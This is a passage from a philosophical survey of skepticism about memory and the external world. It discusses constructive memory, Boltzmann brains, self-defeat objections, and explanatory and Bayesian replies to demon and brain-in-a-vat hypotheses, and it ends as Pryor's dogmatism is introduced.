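Plato compared memory to a wax tablet that keeps impressions, and Augustine compared it to a storehouse. In the twentieth century, psychologists largely gave up this picture. They found that people store information selectively, combine it with background knowledge, and add details from the situation in which they recall it. If Ruth usually has honey on her porridge, she may seem to remember having it this morning because her memory filled in that detail. In the much-studied misinformation effect, someone witnesses an event, later hears a misleading account of it, and then "remembers" details from the account.

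These findings do not show that memory is mostly wrong. A constructed memory can be accurate, and Kourken Michaelian argues that episodic memory generates new content without becoming less accurate overall. Details filled in from what usually happens will often be true, as they are if Ruth really had honey. A witness can also remember an event better after hearing an *accurate* account of it.

The findings have more effect on theories of how memory justifies beliefs. If memory only preserved beliefs, only its conditional reliability would matter. But if it also creates new beliefs, there may be no earlier belief whose truth could pass to the new one, and overall reliability matters as well. *The justificatory power of memory experience* raises a difficulty for dogmatism, roughly the view that seeming to remember something is enough to give some justification for believing it. Teng compares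 certain kinds of memory construction with cases in which a person's beliefs or wishes influence what they see. If a jealous man's suspicion makes a friendly smile look flirtatious, we may doubt that the look of the smile gives him much reason for his suspicion. Something similar may be true when an expectation shapes a memory. Teng still thinks that constructed memories can justify beliefs, and proposes a different account of how.

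Frise draws a more limited skeptical conclusion. Most people falsely assume that episodic memory works like an archive. If their justification for believing what they remember depends essentially on that assumption, they may not *know* what happened even when they are right. Their beliefs could still be justified, since a reasonable belief can rest on a mistake.

Constructive memory gives the radical skeptic a well-documented way that memory can be wrong, but it does not widen the gap in premise 4. She also cannot use the research to show that memory is untrustworthy without trusting some memories. Psychologists compare what people recall with what really happened, which they know from recordings and notes that they take to come from the past.

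### Brains that form by chance

Russell offered no reason to think that his hypothesis was true, but some physical theories seem to make a similar one probable. They predict observers called Boltzmann brains, after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, which form when particles happen to come together in the arrangement of a conscious brain. Such a brain could have Ruth's exact apparent memories even if the breakfast she seems to remember never happened.

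The reasoning depends on entropy, roughly a measure of disorder. A gas left alone settles into a disordered state, but over an enormous time its random motion will occasionally produce a little order, and very rarely a lot. A single brain is a much smaller piece of order than a planet on which brains evolve, so it is far more likely to form by chance. *The Thermodynamic Arrow* similarly argues that, on Boltzmann's way of measuring probability, fake records and memories are much more likely to arise than the events they seem to record. If the universe goes on long enough after the stars have burned out, brains with Ruth's present experiences may vastly outnumber ordinary people with those experiences.

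In *Advancing the Boltzmann Brain Skeptical Challenge*, Pittard explains how this becomes a skeptical argument. Leading cosmological models arguably predict a great many Boltzmann brains. Suppose that, over the whole history of the universe, a thousand observers have exactly Ruth's experiences and 999 of them are Boltzmann brains. Ruth can't tell from her evidence which observer she is, so according to a principle of indifference, she should be 99.9 percent confident that she is a Boltzmann brain and should therefore distrust her memory.

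But Ruth's only reason to think there are so many Boltzmann brains is that scientists seem to have told her so. If she is one of these brains, no scientist has told her anything. Carroll (2017), in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, objects that theories on which most observers are Boltzmann brains are "cognitively unstable", since anyone who accepts them loses the evidence for them. Pittard agrees that the traditional argument fails for this reason. It would require Ruth both to trust the reports about cosmology and not to trust them.

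Wolpert, Rovelli and Scharnhorst (2025), in *Disentangling Boltzmann brains, the time-asymmetry of memory, and the second law*, explain how the argument for Boltzmann brains depends on memory. Laws of physics relate what happens at different times, so present data alone cannot establish them. A physicist must also assume that her records reliably show how past experiments began, since, as they remark, squiggles in a laboratory notebook can't by themselves show that anyone did the experiments. If she makes that assumption, she can infer the laws, but she has also assumed that she is not a chance fluctuation. If she doesn't, she has no argument for the laws, and so none for Boltzmann brains.

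Wolpert and colleagues argue, however, that this undermines an argument for the hypothesis but does not show that the hypothesis is false. They also describe a version that avoids the instability, in which the universe fluctuated into an ordered state around 1000 CE and has been growing more disordered ever since. Records of experiments from the last thousand years would then be accurate, so a physicist could trust the evidence for her theories. Ruth would be right about her porridge, but apparent records of ancient Rome would not have come from ancient Rome.

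Wolpert and colleagues take no position on this hypothesis. They mainly argue that the theory of how entropy changes does not settle which facts to start from. If we start only from the universe's present entropy, we will infer that entropy was higher in the past, which leads to Boltzmann brains, but we will infer the ordinary past if we start only from low entropy at the Big Bang. They think we should use all the data we consider reliable, including the evidence about the Big Bang, and that for suitable values this rules out the standard Boltzmann brain hypothesis. The radical skeptic will ask why we consider those data reliable.

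Elga (2025), in *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability*, denies that there is any instability. He imagines someone who swallows what she thinks is an aspirin and then seems to read on the bottle that it contains Labelscramble, a drug that makes people hallucinate random drug labels. If she concludes that she took Labelscramble, she can no longer trust what she read. But if she was certain beforehand that she would have this experience only if she had taken the drug, the experience still proves that she took it, because her reasoning does not depend on her being able to read labels. Evidence can therefore discredit the source it seems to come from and still support a conclusion. In principle, the same could be true of evidence for being a Boltzmann brain.

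Elga does not think that it is true in practice. Random brains could have a far wider range of experiences than people do, most of them chaotic, so any particular orderly experience is much less likely for a random brain. Dogramaci and Schoenfield (2024), in *Why I Am Not A Boltzmann Brain*, build their reply on this point. Let BB be the hypothesis that Ruth is a Boltzmann brain, OO the hypothesis that she is an ordinary observer, and E her total evidence. If these are the only possibilities, Bayes' theorem gives:

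Pr(BB given E) / Pr(OO given E) = [Pr(BB) / Pr(OO)] × [Pr(E given BB) / Pr(E given OO)]

If the initial odds that Ruth is a Boltzmann brain were 1 to 100, her evidence would have to be at least a hundred times as likely for a Boltzmann brain as for an ordinary person to make the odds even. Orderly experiences like hers are less likely for a Boltzmann brain, so the odds go down. Dogramaci and Schoenfield conclude that evidence for a universe full of Boltzmann brains is not evidence that one is such a brain.

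This seems a good answer to someone who was confident about the past until she read about cosmology, but it is not meant to answer the radical skeptic. Dogramaci and Schoenfield assume that traditional skepticism has an answer, and therefore that the initial odds are low. The radical skeptic asks what entitles Ruth to those odds before she has relied on memory.

*Realism about the external world* (2026), an exchange between philosophical opponents, includes another argument that appeals to the disorder around a Boltzmann brain. According to this argument, the brain's state would be almost uncorrelated with its surroundings, so whatever it observed next would have almost nothing to do with what it seemed to remember. Ruth's observations do fit what she seems to remember. But to notice that her kitchen looks as it did a moment ago, she has to remember how it looked, and a brain that formed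 just now could have that apparent memory too.

Pittard thinks both sides have worried about the wrong possibility. If the evidence seems to support a theory that would discredit it, Ruth has reason to suspect that something has misled her about the evidence, even if she is certainly not a Boltzmann brain. Elga similarly says that, on some assumptions, a person should conclude that *something* is badly wrong while giving little credence to any particular explanation, such as insanity, a conspiracy or being a brain in a vat. How far this supports radical skepticism depends on where the error is likely to be. For example, if cosmologists have probably made a mistake about the distant future, Ruth can still trust her memory of breakfast.

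### Three charges of self-defeat

Any case against memory relies on memory, so many people suspect that the skeptic's argument undermines itself. Don Locke noted that to show that memory is unreliable, we would have to cite occasions when it failed, which we know of only by remembering. The underdetermination skeptic does not need such examples, because she argues from the possibility of error. But her opponents can still argue in three ways that her argument undermines itself.

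The simplest version starts from the skeptic's conclusion that no memory belief is justified. If that is true, she is not justified in believing that her premises are true or that they support the conclusion, since she relies on memory for both. Her argument therefore cannot give anyone a good reason to accept skepticism about memory. Frise and McCain grant this but find it of little help. They point out that memory beliefs could be unjustified even if nobody could justifiably believe that they are, and that this might be why the skeptic lacks justification for her conclusion.

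Frise and McCain prefer a dilemma about how badly memory could work. If it worked so badly that people could not have beliefs, nobody would have unjustified memory beliefs, and skepticism would be harmless. If it works well enough for people to have beliefs, it works at least moderately well, since it retains the information and concepts that beliefs require. One might object to the first half that people without beliefs could still have good reasons for believing things but fail to respond to them. Frise and McCain answer that creatures with so little memory would have no concepts and could not have reasons for belief, just as granite and amoebas cannot.

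Given the dilemma, the skeptic cannot coherently claim that Ruth's beliefs are unjustified while supposing that her memory is too impaired to hold any. But the skeptic doesn't need to suppose this. The people in Russell's story have many beliefs and concepts, and their memories work "moderately well" in the required sense, although almost everything they believe about the past is false. Frise and McCain therefore need their explanatory argument to get from the claim that memory works moderately well to the claim that it is conditionally reliable.

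A more recent version of the charge is that skeptical arguments about memory are "self-hollowing", because their conclusions take away whatever made their premises plausible. Someone who accepts the inferential underdetermination principle may do so because she remembers considering cases such as Bill and Phil and finding that the principle explained them. If memory justifies nothing, her reflection on those cases no longer supports the principle. Because this objection challenges the premises, whereas the first challenged belief in the conclusion, it better explains why the argument cannot leave anyone with a stable reason for being a skeptic.

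This objection still does not show that any premise is false. The premises lose their support only if memory provides none, and in that case Ruth's belief about breakfast loses its support too. Suppose someone finds a drawer full of unsigned notes, one of which reads "Nothing written in this drawer is evidence of anything." If that is true, the note gives her no reason to believe it. But she cannot conclude that the other notes are good evidence. She would need an independent reason to trust them, or an argument that she does not need one.

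The skeptic can also present her argument as a paradox, without endorsing it. Opponents who trust their memories will reject the conclusion, but they still have to work out which premise to give up. Pointing out that the skeptic cannot justifiably believe the conclusion does not settle this, because it leaves open whether an apparent memory can justify a belief without a supporting argument, and whether there is a good argument from apparent memories to the past.

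## Whether ordinary beliefs are the best explanation of our evidence

Some philosophers accept that a good argument must connect Ruth's evidence to her beliefs, and they try to supply one. If they succeed, she can infer from her experience that there is probably a table, and the skeptic is wrong to claim that no such reasoning exists.

Descartes tried to do this with an argument from God. He held that his idea of a perfect being could only have come from such a being, so God exists. He also held that a perfect being would not deceive. People, he argued, are strongly and naturally inclined to believe that bodies cause their sensory experiences, and they have no faculty that could show this belief to be false. If it were false, God would be a deceiver, so bodies exist. Antoine Arnauld objected that this argument is circular. Descartes relied on what he clearly and distinctly perceived to prove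 that God exists, but he also held that we can be sure such perceptions are true only because God exists. Descartes answered that he needed God's guarantee only for proofs he remembered, not for what he was clearly perceiving at the time. Even if this answer removes the circle, few philosophers now accept his proof that God exists.

Most recent attempts use inference to the best explanation, accepting a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its competitors do. Suppose Ruth finds wet footprints in the hall and a dripping umbrella in the stand, and concludes that her husband has walked home in the rain. Two separate accidents with a watering can would also explain the water, but her explanation needs only one event. *Skepticism and Spatial Objects* (Hasan 2018) sets out the usual criteria. Other things being equal, an explanation is better the more it explains and the fewer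 objects, kinds of object and laws it needs.

For perception, the argument starts from the orderliness of experience. Littlejohn (2014), in *Skeptical Thoughts Concerning Explanationism and Skepticism*, lists the features its defenders cite: experience is regular within each sense, the senses agree with one another, and things usually appear where and how people expect. For example, Ruth sees the edge of the table, feels it where it looks to be, and finds it there again after lunch. On the real-world hypothesis, this happens because she lives among stable three-dimensional objects, roughly the ones she believes in. Defenders claim that this hypothesis explains her experience better than any skeptical hypothesis.

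### Why a computer needs extra rules

The best-known defense of that claim is Vogel's (1990) *Cartesian Skepticism and Inference to the Best Explanation*. Vogel considers a skeptical hypothesis in which every ordinary cause has a counterpart. In the ordinary world, wind from an open window moves a sheet of paper on a desk, and someone sees it move. In the skeptic's world, a computer has one file for the wind and another for the paper. The first file activates the second, which causes the same visual experience. The two hypotheses may therefore seem to explain experience equally well.

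Vogel replies that real objects obey some rules just by being in space. For example, two bowls cannot be in the same place at once. The computer has to represent each bowl's place by some other property, such as a stored number, and two files can store the same number. To reproduce Ruth's experience, the skeptic must therefore add a law that no two bowl files ever store the same number.

Distances provide another example. If Ruth's table is two meters from the stove, and the stove is three meters from the door, the table cannot be nine meters from the door, because no side of a triangle is longer than the other two together (the triangle inequality). But a computer can store the numbers 2, 3 and 9 as easily as 2, 3 and 4, so the skeptic needs another law to exclude the first set. The real-world hypothesis needs no such law, because geometry already excludes those distances. Vogel concludes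 that the skeptic's explanation is more complicated and therefore worse.

Hasan doubts the example of the bowls. If bowls consist of particles, it may be only the forces between the particles that prevent two bowls from occupying the same place, and those forces could have been different. The real-world hypothesis would then need a law to explain this too. The triangle inequality is a better example, since it belongs to the geometry of space and does not depend on what fills it.

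*Skepticism and elegance* (2013) raises a different objection, that Vogel ignores the gap between an object's having a property and its appearing to have it. A square tabletop does not look square merely by being square. Light, eyes and a brain must first turn the shape into an experience, and geometry does not explain why a certain brain state should be the experience of seeing a square. The real-world hypothesis therefore also needs laws linking brain states to experiences. This may not matter much when the rival is a brain in a vat, because the skeptic needs such laws too. It matters more when the rival is a demon who produces experiences without using a brain.

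### A demon who imagines a kitchen

The skeptic can also use a demon to avoid Vogel's argument. Suppose the demon imagines a complete spatial world, and his thoughts about it cause Ruth's experiences. If he understands geometry perfectly, he cannot imagine a stove three meters from a door and a table that is two meters from the stove but nine meters from the door. His thoughts therefore conform to the triangle inequality as strictly as real tables do, and the skeptic does not need an additional law to explain why.

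Kevin McCain answered this objection on Vogel's behalf in a 2014 book. In his view, the skeptic still has to add that the demon carries out a plan involving an imagined space and never changes it. Hasan objects that the real-world hypothesis includes similar assumptions, because the world could have had a different layout, or one that changed from day to day. If the demon's constancy counts as an extra assumption, the stability of the world's layout does too.

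McCain also argues that the demon hypothesis raises many questions that nobody could answer, such as why the demon deceives Ruth at all and why he chose porridge. In 2003, Laurence BonJour made a related comparison between what he called analog and digital explanations. An analog explanation, such as the real-world hypothesis, explains experience by the features of the objects themselves. A digital explanation, such as the demon hypothesis, appeals to a *representation* of those objects and something that turns the representation into experiences.

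BonJour suggests that a digital explanation, in which a demon or machine imitates the effects of the objects it represents, can go wrong in more ways than the real-world hypothesis. Both require that objects like those represented would account for our experience, but the digital explanation also requires that the demon or machine can successfully imitate their effects. Two independent claims are less likely to be true together than either is alone, so this extra condition could make the real-world hypothesis more probable. BonJour himself notices, however, that this reasoning fails if the deceiver is God. God can necessarily imitate any physical world, and adding a necessary truth to a claim does not make it less probable. Another problem is that the argument concerns how many conditions each explanation must meet to account for the experience, and an explanation that would account for it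 perfectly may still be false.

### One bowl seen from many places

Hasan thinks these arguments are on the right track but need to show in more detail what real shapes explain. He uses perspectival projections. An object's projection is the flat outline a viewer would get by tracing the object on a window in front of it. We can work out this outline by geometry alone, given the object's shape and the viewer's position. The circular rim of Ruth's porridge bowl projects a circle when viewed from directly above, a line when viewed from level with the rim, and an ellipse from almost everywhere else.

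A single projection reveals little about the object. Three lines that meet in a Y could come from the corner of a box, or from three separate sticks that happen to line up. But if the viewer moves a little to the side, the lines from a box still meet, while those from the sticks separate. A series of views can therefore confirm one shape and rule out others. Similarly, when Ruth looks out of a train window, nearby bushes rush past and a distant barn hardly moves. The geometry of projection implies this pattern if she is moving past objects at different distances.

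According to Hasan, the real-world hypothesis has the advantage of explaining all the different views of a bowl by one kind of process. In the computer version of the skeptical hypothesis, one file stands for the bowl and other files stand for its projections, and the skeptic must explain why each position of the viewer activates the right projection file. If she links positions to files one at a time, she needs a long list of unrelated facts, while the real-world hypothesis needs a single relation.

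The skeptic need not connect Ruth's views of the bowl one at a time, though. A video game stores an object's shape once and uses one general procedure to calculate how the object looks from any position. A computer that did this for Ruth would provide a unified explanation of all her views of the bowl. But this would also be what BonJour calls a digital explanation, because the program represents a spatial world and then calculates experiences from it. This raises the question of what the representation adds to the explanation.

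Hasan answers that the demon hypothesis adds an intention to deceive Ruth. The demon, or whoever wrote the program, must also have thoughts or data corresponding to every object that the real-world hypothesis uses to explain experience. Hasan points out that one of the two minds in the demon hypothesis must therefore contain an entire world in detail, contrary to the common view that the hypothesis is simpler because it involves only two minds.

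The skeptic might leave out the demon's intention and say that its thoughts cause Ruth's experiences directly. Hasan replies that the skeptic then could not explain why Ruth experiences so little of what the demon imagines. The demon imagines a world with atoms, galaxies and other people's kitchens, but Ruth sees only things of moderate size near where she seems to be. The real-world hypothesis explains this selection, because only some things affect her eyes, while the demon hypothesis explains it only if the demon wants her to see some things and not others.

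This seems to be the best explanatory argument against a demon, but it shows only that the skeptic has to posit something extra. Counting posits does not establish how much less likely this makes her hypothesis.

### Whether the deceiver explains just as much

Bergmann devotes a chapter of his book to inferential replies and concludes that none succeeds. He has since defended this conclusion against William Lycan, who thinks it obvious that ordinary beliefs explain experience better than skeptical hypotheses do. Both find the demon hypothesis ridiculous, but Bergmann's reason for rejecting it is not that it explains experience badly, and he suspects that this is not other people's reason either.

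Bergmann's rule that people must set aside what they know by perception applies here, and he adds that they must set aside any direct intuition that the demon hypothesis is absurd. These rules affect the criteria for comparing explanations. One of Lycan's criteria is conservatism, or fit with what we already believe. The ordinary view fits Ruth's beliefs far better than the demon hypothesis does, but most of those beliefs are the ordinary view. Bergmann thinks that once she sets aside the disputed beliefs, the ordinary view fits the rest no better than the demon hypothesis does.

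Lycan also argues that the demon hypothesis leaves more questions unanswered, because we would keep all our present questions about physics and psychology and gain new ones about the demon. Bergmann denies that we would keep the old ones. If there are no tables, nobody has to explain why tables are solid. The skeptic has to explain only why it *seems* to Ruth that they are, and can always answer that the deceiver wants Ruth to believe in the ordinary world. In his book, Bergmann filled in some of the deceiver's motives and methods. Lycan persuaded him that this was a mistake, because the details could be filled in many different ways, and Bergmann now prefers to leave them unspecified.

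The skeptic's single answer explains less than Bergmann suggests. Suppose Ruth seems to see a round bowl with a chip on the left. The deceiver's desire that she believe in an ordinary world does not explain this, since ordinary worlds differ in countless ways. He must want her to seem to see that bowl with that chip. If his plan includes all such details, it is as complicated as the world it replaces. But the bare hypothesis of a world of physical objects does not explain the chip either. Both sides need detailed hypotheses to explain the details of her experience, which leaves Hasan's point that the skeptic needs the deceiver as well.

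Lycan also calls the demon hypothesis *ad hoc* because it is parasitic on the ordinary one. Bergmann replies that scientists often keep much of an existing theory, change part of it and end up with one that is as good or better. This is true, but scientists usually make such changes to explain or predict something that the old theory did not, whereas the skeptic changes the ordinary hypothesis only so that nothing observable will be different.

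### Better, truer and good enough

Even if the real-world hypothesis is simpler, Ruth still needs a reason to think that simpler explanations are more likely to be true. We might point to how often simple theories have succeeded in science, but we know that record through perception and memory. Hasan sets this worry aside by assuming that better explanations are more probable and arguing only against a skeptic who grants this.

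Lycan thinks the qualities that make an explanation good are basic standards of reasonable belief, so we need no further reason to think they indicate truth. In his view, asking for proof that they do assumes a rival theory of justification. Bergmann objects that if someone came to think that beliefs based on good explanations were not likely to be true, she would have a defeater for them, however elegant the explanations were. He seems right, but it doesn't follow that she must first prove that elegance indicates truth. People generally don't demand such a proof for deduction or for reasoning from samples, and a skeptic who demands it here has moved from doubting perception to doubting all reasoning that goes beyond deduction.

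Even if the comparison between explanations indicates which is more likely to be true, being the best one might not be enough. In his chapter on perception, Bergmann also asks whether the ordinary hypothesis is "sufficiently good" as well as the best explanation. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that on Ruth's evidence the real-world hypothesis has a probability of 0.4 and twelve incompatible skeptical hypotheses have a probability of 0.05 each. The real-world hypothesis is the best explanation, since it is eight times as probable as any rival. But the rivals have a combined probability of 0.6, so the real-world hypothesis is more likely to be false than true.

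Hasan accepts that a justified belief must be more probable than its negation. He is inclined to think that the real-world hypothesis is more probable than all its rivals together, but he says he is trying to show only that it is much better than the *traditional* skeptical hypotheses. His reply is therefore incomplete. It would answer a skeptic who claims that Ruth's evidence fails to favor the belief that there is a table over one particular vat hypothesis. But a skeptic who requires good reasoning from her experience to that belief can accept this comparison and still ask why the belief is more probable than all its rivals together.

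### Working out the odds

To find out how far ahead the real-world hypothesis is, we need probabilities. Let RW be the real-world hypothesis, V the hypothesis that Ruth is a brain in a vat, and C the fact that her experience is coherent, so that it looks like a world of lasting objects. Bayes' theorem works here as it did for Boltzmann brains. We multiply the prior odds of RW to V, which are the odds before we take C into account, by how many times more probable C is given RW than given V.

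If both hypotheses predict C equally well, we multiply the prior odds by 1, so they do not change. Someone who began with odds of 3 to 1 for the real world will still have those odds after a lifetime of orderly experience. This is the probabilistic form of the skeptic's claim that Ruth cannot tell from experience which world she is in, and it also underlies an objection to the view that experience justifies beliefs directly. But predicting C equally well does not make the hypotheses equally probable, because any prior odds in favor of the real world remain.

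Huemer (2016), in *Serious Theories and Skeptical Theories*, argues that the vat hypothesis predicts experience less well than ordinary beliefs do. In its broad version, a computer stimulates a brain to produce experiences of some kind. Nearly any experience is compatible with this, so the hypothesis does little to predict the kind Ruth has.

He illustrates this with a program that assigns a random color to each point in a 1,000-by-1,000 grid. He generated 200 images, and all of them looked like static. If we treated every possible sequence of experiences as equally likely, a brain in a vat would almost certainly experience something just as meaningless.

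The skeptic can object that scientists do not choose experiences at random, so Huemer also considers the scientists' purposes and abilities. They might want the brain to feel pleasure, to have nothing but a sensation of purple, or to enjoy a funny or beautiful simulation. Only a few purposes would lead them to produce a flawless imitation of an ordinary, rather dull life. They would also need nearly perfect equipment and a program that is longer than any we have ever seen but has no noticeable bugs. On most versions of the story, then, Ruth's experience would be noticeably different from what it is.

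Huemer gives no figures for this, but invented ones illustrate the argument. Suppose that RW and V each have a prior probability of 0.1, with the remaining 0.8 going to other possibilities, and that the probability of C is 0.5 given RW and 0.001 given V. The prior odds are even, and C is 500 times as likely given RW as given V, so the posterior odds are 500 to 1 in favor of RW.

The skeptic's obvious response is to build coherence into the hypothesis. The narrow version says that Ruth is a brain in a vat and the scientists are giving her coherent experiences. It predicts C with certainty, but its prior probability is only 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001. If we build coherence into the real-world hypothesis as well, its prior is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The two narrow hypotheses predict C equally well, so C leaves the odds between them at their prior value, which is again 500 to 1. Huemer compares the skeptic's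 move to pushing a bump around under a rug.

| | Prior probability | Probability of C | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real world, broad | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Vat, broad | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Real world with C built in | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Vat with C built in | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.0001 |

In a blog exchange about Huemer's *Knowledge, Reality, and Value*, a critic raised the same question, asking why we should not compare the real world with a simulation of it. Huemer again begins his answer by treating such a simulation as the general vat hypothesis with further assumptions.

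His reasoning also explains why people reject some theories unrelated to skepticism. When Isaac Newton explained the planets' orbits by gravity, someone could have suggested instead that God was pushing the planets along those paths. God could equally well have pushed them along any others, so this theory gives us little reason to expect the paths they follow. Adding that God wanted exactly those paths makes the theory fit, but it also makes the theory less likely from the start.

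Huemer accepts that the real-world hypothesis, like any other broad hypothesis, does not make Ruth's exact experiences probable. It is compatible with her being an octopus or living on Mars. His comparison uses only general features of her experiences, such as coherence and the absence of computer faults, and he thinks the real-world hypothesis predicts these much better.

### Where the prior probabilities come from

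Most of the disagreement is about the inputs to this calculation. Huemer admits that he has very little idea what the prior probability of the real-world hypothesis is, but he thinks he only needs to compare it with that of the brain-in-a-vat hypothesis. He considers the two broad hypotheses about equally simple and general, and the real-world hypothesis if anything more intuitive, so he sees no reason to give the vat hypothesis a vastly higher prior.

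Huemer's estimate of how well the real-world hypothesis (RW) predicts coherence also needs an assumption, because even perfectly accurate perception of a chaotic world would look like static. He therefore adds to RW that the world contains lasting objects governed by laws. He argues that this gives RW no unfair advantage, because the vat hypothesis includes the same assumption about its vats, brains and computers.

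That is a good reply about vats, but it does not carry over to a demon in a world without matter. Suppose only one in a thousand possible physical worlds is orderly enough to produce coherent experience, and only one in a thousand possible demons would choose to produce it. If the two broad hypotheses are equally probable at the start, they remain equally probable given our coherent experience. Huemer extends his argument to deceiving gods because they could change the course of experience whenever they liked. But to show that the real-world hypothesis is more probable, he would need to show that orderly worlds make up a larger share of possible physical worlds than interested deceivers do of possible demons, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure either share.

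Huemer relies on the principle of indifference, according to which possibilities are equally probable when we have no reason to favor any of them. This principle can give conflicting answers. Suppose we know only that a 100-mile trip took between one and two hours. If all durations are equally likely, the chance that it took less than an hour and a half is 1/2. But the average speed was between 50 and 100 miles per hour, and a trip of under an hour and a half requires an average speed above about 67. If all average speeds are equally likely, the chance is 2/3.

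Huemer thinks 2/3 is correct because the speed explains the duration, and we should apply the principle to the quantity that explains the other. In the brain-in-a-vat case, he thinks this means considering the scientists' aims and abilities, not the possible sequences of experience. Since both methods favor the real-world hypothesis, he argues that a skeptic who prefers another method has to provide it.

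Some philosophers deny that we can know any probabilities without experience. Huemer argues that we must know some this way if we know any at all, because nobody directly observes a probability, and observations support a conclusion about probability only if we already have reason to think they make it likely. If that reason always had to come from further observations, there would be a regress. He adds that skeptics need probabilities too, since being unable to say how probable it is that the table exists does not make its existence improbable.

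This works against a skeptic who asserts that Ruth is no more likely to be seeing a table than to be a brain in a vat. It is less effective against the inferential underdetermination principle, on which Ruth lacks justification for believing there is a table if she cannot infer it by good reasoning. If nobody can assess the relevant probabilities, nobody can complete Huemer's inference, and the skeptic reaches her conclusion without assigning any probabilities herself.

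Bergmann's restriction on intuitions also applies here. Huemer treats some judgments about prior probability as intuitive, including the judgment that the two broad hypotheses are roughly equally probable at the start. Bergmann's rules seem to allow a general intuition about indifference. But if someone gives the demon hypothesis a low prior because it seems ridiculous to her, she has rejected skepticism by intuition, and the explanatory argument has contributed little.

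Huemer's argument nevertheless shows that the skeptic cannot make her hypothesis as good an explanation as our ordinary beliefs just by making it fit the evidence, because each detail she adds makes it initially less probable. He allows that someone might find a strange hypothesis that predicts experiences like ours and could not have explained very different ones. We would then treat it as a serious proposal about what the world is like, as Copernicus's contemporaries might have treated his theory that the Earth moves.

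### The evidence we have to remember

All of these arguments rely on more than one experience. Ruth's experiences of the bowl support a conclusion about its shape only because she has seen it from several places, and a single moment cannot show that experience is regular. Littlejohn thinks this is a serious problem for anyone who claims that perceptual beliefs need such an argument. To know that her experience has been orderly, Ruth must know about her past experiences. But if scientists put her brain in a vat a moment ago and gave it false memories, she never had the experiences she seems to remember.

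Littlejohn poses a dilemma for the explanatory argument. If a single apparent memory can justify Ruth's belief about what she experienced earlier, even though a deceived brain could have the same one, then there seems to be no reason why a single visual experience could not justify her belief that there is a table. If the memory cannot justify her belief, she has no access to the data the argument needs. He adds that seeing a hand doesn't feel like drawing a conclusion from many observations. Reynolds, in *Effective Sceptical Hypotheses*, suggests that skeptical arguments, by offering a rival explanation of our experience, mislead us into treating perceptual beliefs as if they depended on being the best explanation.

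The defender can reply that the data are Ruth's *present* apparent memories. She seems to remember seeing the bowl from above and from the side, and these apparent memories fit together as views of one round bowl. She can ask what best explains this without assuming that any of them is true. The reply avoids Littlejohn's dilemma, but it reduces the evidence to whatever she can hold in mind at once. The explanatory argument must then also establish the reliability of memory before, or together with, the existence of the table.

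### The best explanation of having beliefs at all

Frise and McCain offer an explanatory argument for memory that uses hardly any data. They start from the conclusion of their dilemma, that memory works at least moderately well, and claim that the best explanation for this is that memory is conditionally reliable.

Frise and McCain argue for this step by comparing memory to a refrigerator. If a cauliflower is still cool after two hours in a refrigerator, perhaps the refrigerator works. Or perhaps it cools only cauliflower, but that would require something special about cauliflower or some odd mechanism inside. Similarly, a memory that kept concepts and beliefs well enough for skepticism to be a problem, but regularly turned true beliefs into false ones, would need an additional mechanism to change them, which Frise and McCain regard as *ad hoc*. More tentatively, they infer that memory works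 well in general, since a faculty that is good in one respect and bad in others would also need a special explanation.

If this reasoning is sound, one might expect it to vindicate any faculty. Frise and McCain consider an imaginary faculty of wishful thinking that produces beliefs. Someone might argue that it must work moderately well, because otherwise we would have no wishful beliefs to worry about. Frise and McCain answer that people could have beliefs however badly this faculty worked, and that the same is true of perception. Memory is different because without it there would be no beliefs of any kind.

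That answer protects their first step, but the second is more doubtful. It assumes that change needs an extra mechanism and preservation does not. A refrigerator is a poor illustration because it is itself a mechanism for preventing change, and the cauliflower would have gone warm without it. Information also tends to degrade unless something preserves it. Frise and McCain might respond that degraded memories usually produce forgetting, not false beliefs. They often do, but people also fill gaps in their memories with plausible details, and we cannot tell by reflection alone how often those details are wrong. Someone could keep all her concepts and her general knowledge of kitchens while misremembering most of her breakfasts.

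Even a sound argument for conditional reliability would not establish that Ruth ate porridge. Hasan defends a more ambitious argument in a later paper, *The Reliability of Memory*, which develops an idea that Roy Harrod published in 1942. Ruth seems to remember putting a red mug in the cupboard, so she expects to see one when she opens the door. She opens it and has an experience as of a red mug. Hasan argues that the reliability of her memory best explains why she has the experience that her apparent memory led her to expect. If she is aware of the apparent memory, the expectation and the new experience at the same time, she does not have to recall any earlier success.

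The argument thus avoids the most obvious circle, which is using memory to show that memory has been reliable. But this also makes it weaker, because Ruth can be aware of only a few such matches at once. One successful prediction might be luck, and she cannot appeal to thousands of earlier ones without relying on memory again. She could instead ask what explains her now seeming to remember those successes, but a faulty memory might produce that impression too.

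On Russell's hypothesis, the world began five minutes ago with a red mug already in the cupboard and a matching false memory in Ruth's head. She would still find the mug just as she expected, so a critic can ask why the common-sense explanation is better. A defender who answers that the world obviously has a long past assumes what the argument was supposed to show.

Huemer's method suggests a more independent answer. The bare hypothesis that the world began five minutes ago in some unspecified state gives us little reason to expect Ruth's apparent memory, the dirty bowl in the sink and her feeling of fullness to all fit one breakfast. The skeptic can add these matches to the hypothesis, but each addition lowers its prior probability. The ordinary hypothesis explains all three by positing only that Ruth ate breakfast.

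But the ordinary hypothesis must also include the history that led to the breakfast, and the probability of that history depends on our choice of priors. If we treat all possible physical states as equally likely, it is far less probable than a Boltzmann brain with Ruth's apparent memories. If we prefer hypotheses with simple laws and a simple beginning, the ordinary past is much more probable. Most people find the second choice much more reasonable. A skeptic about memory will ask what justifies it, and we can't cite our past success with simple theories without relying on memory.

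## Whether experience justifies belief without a supporting argument

Many philosophers reject the inferential underdetermination principle. They hold that Ruth's experience as of a table is enough to give her justification for believing that there is a table, without any argument from the experience to that conclusion.

### Dogmatism and phenomenal conservatism

Pryor calls his version of this view dogmatism. He takes its main idea from G. E. Moore, who argued that there are external objects because here is one hand and here is another. Moore admitted he could not prove that he had hands, but said he knew it anyway. Pryor holds that whenever a person has an experience as of p, the experience itself gives her immediate, prima facie justification for believing p.

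Justification is immediate if it does not rest on justification for any other proposition. When a driver sees her fuel gauge at "E", her justification for believing that she is out of gas is not immediate, because it rests partly on her justification for believing that the gauge reads "E". This is true even if she comes to believe that she is out of gas without inferring it.

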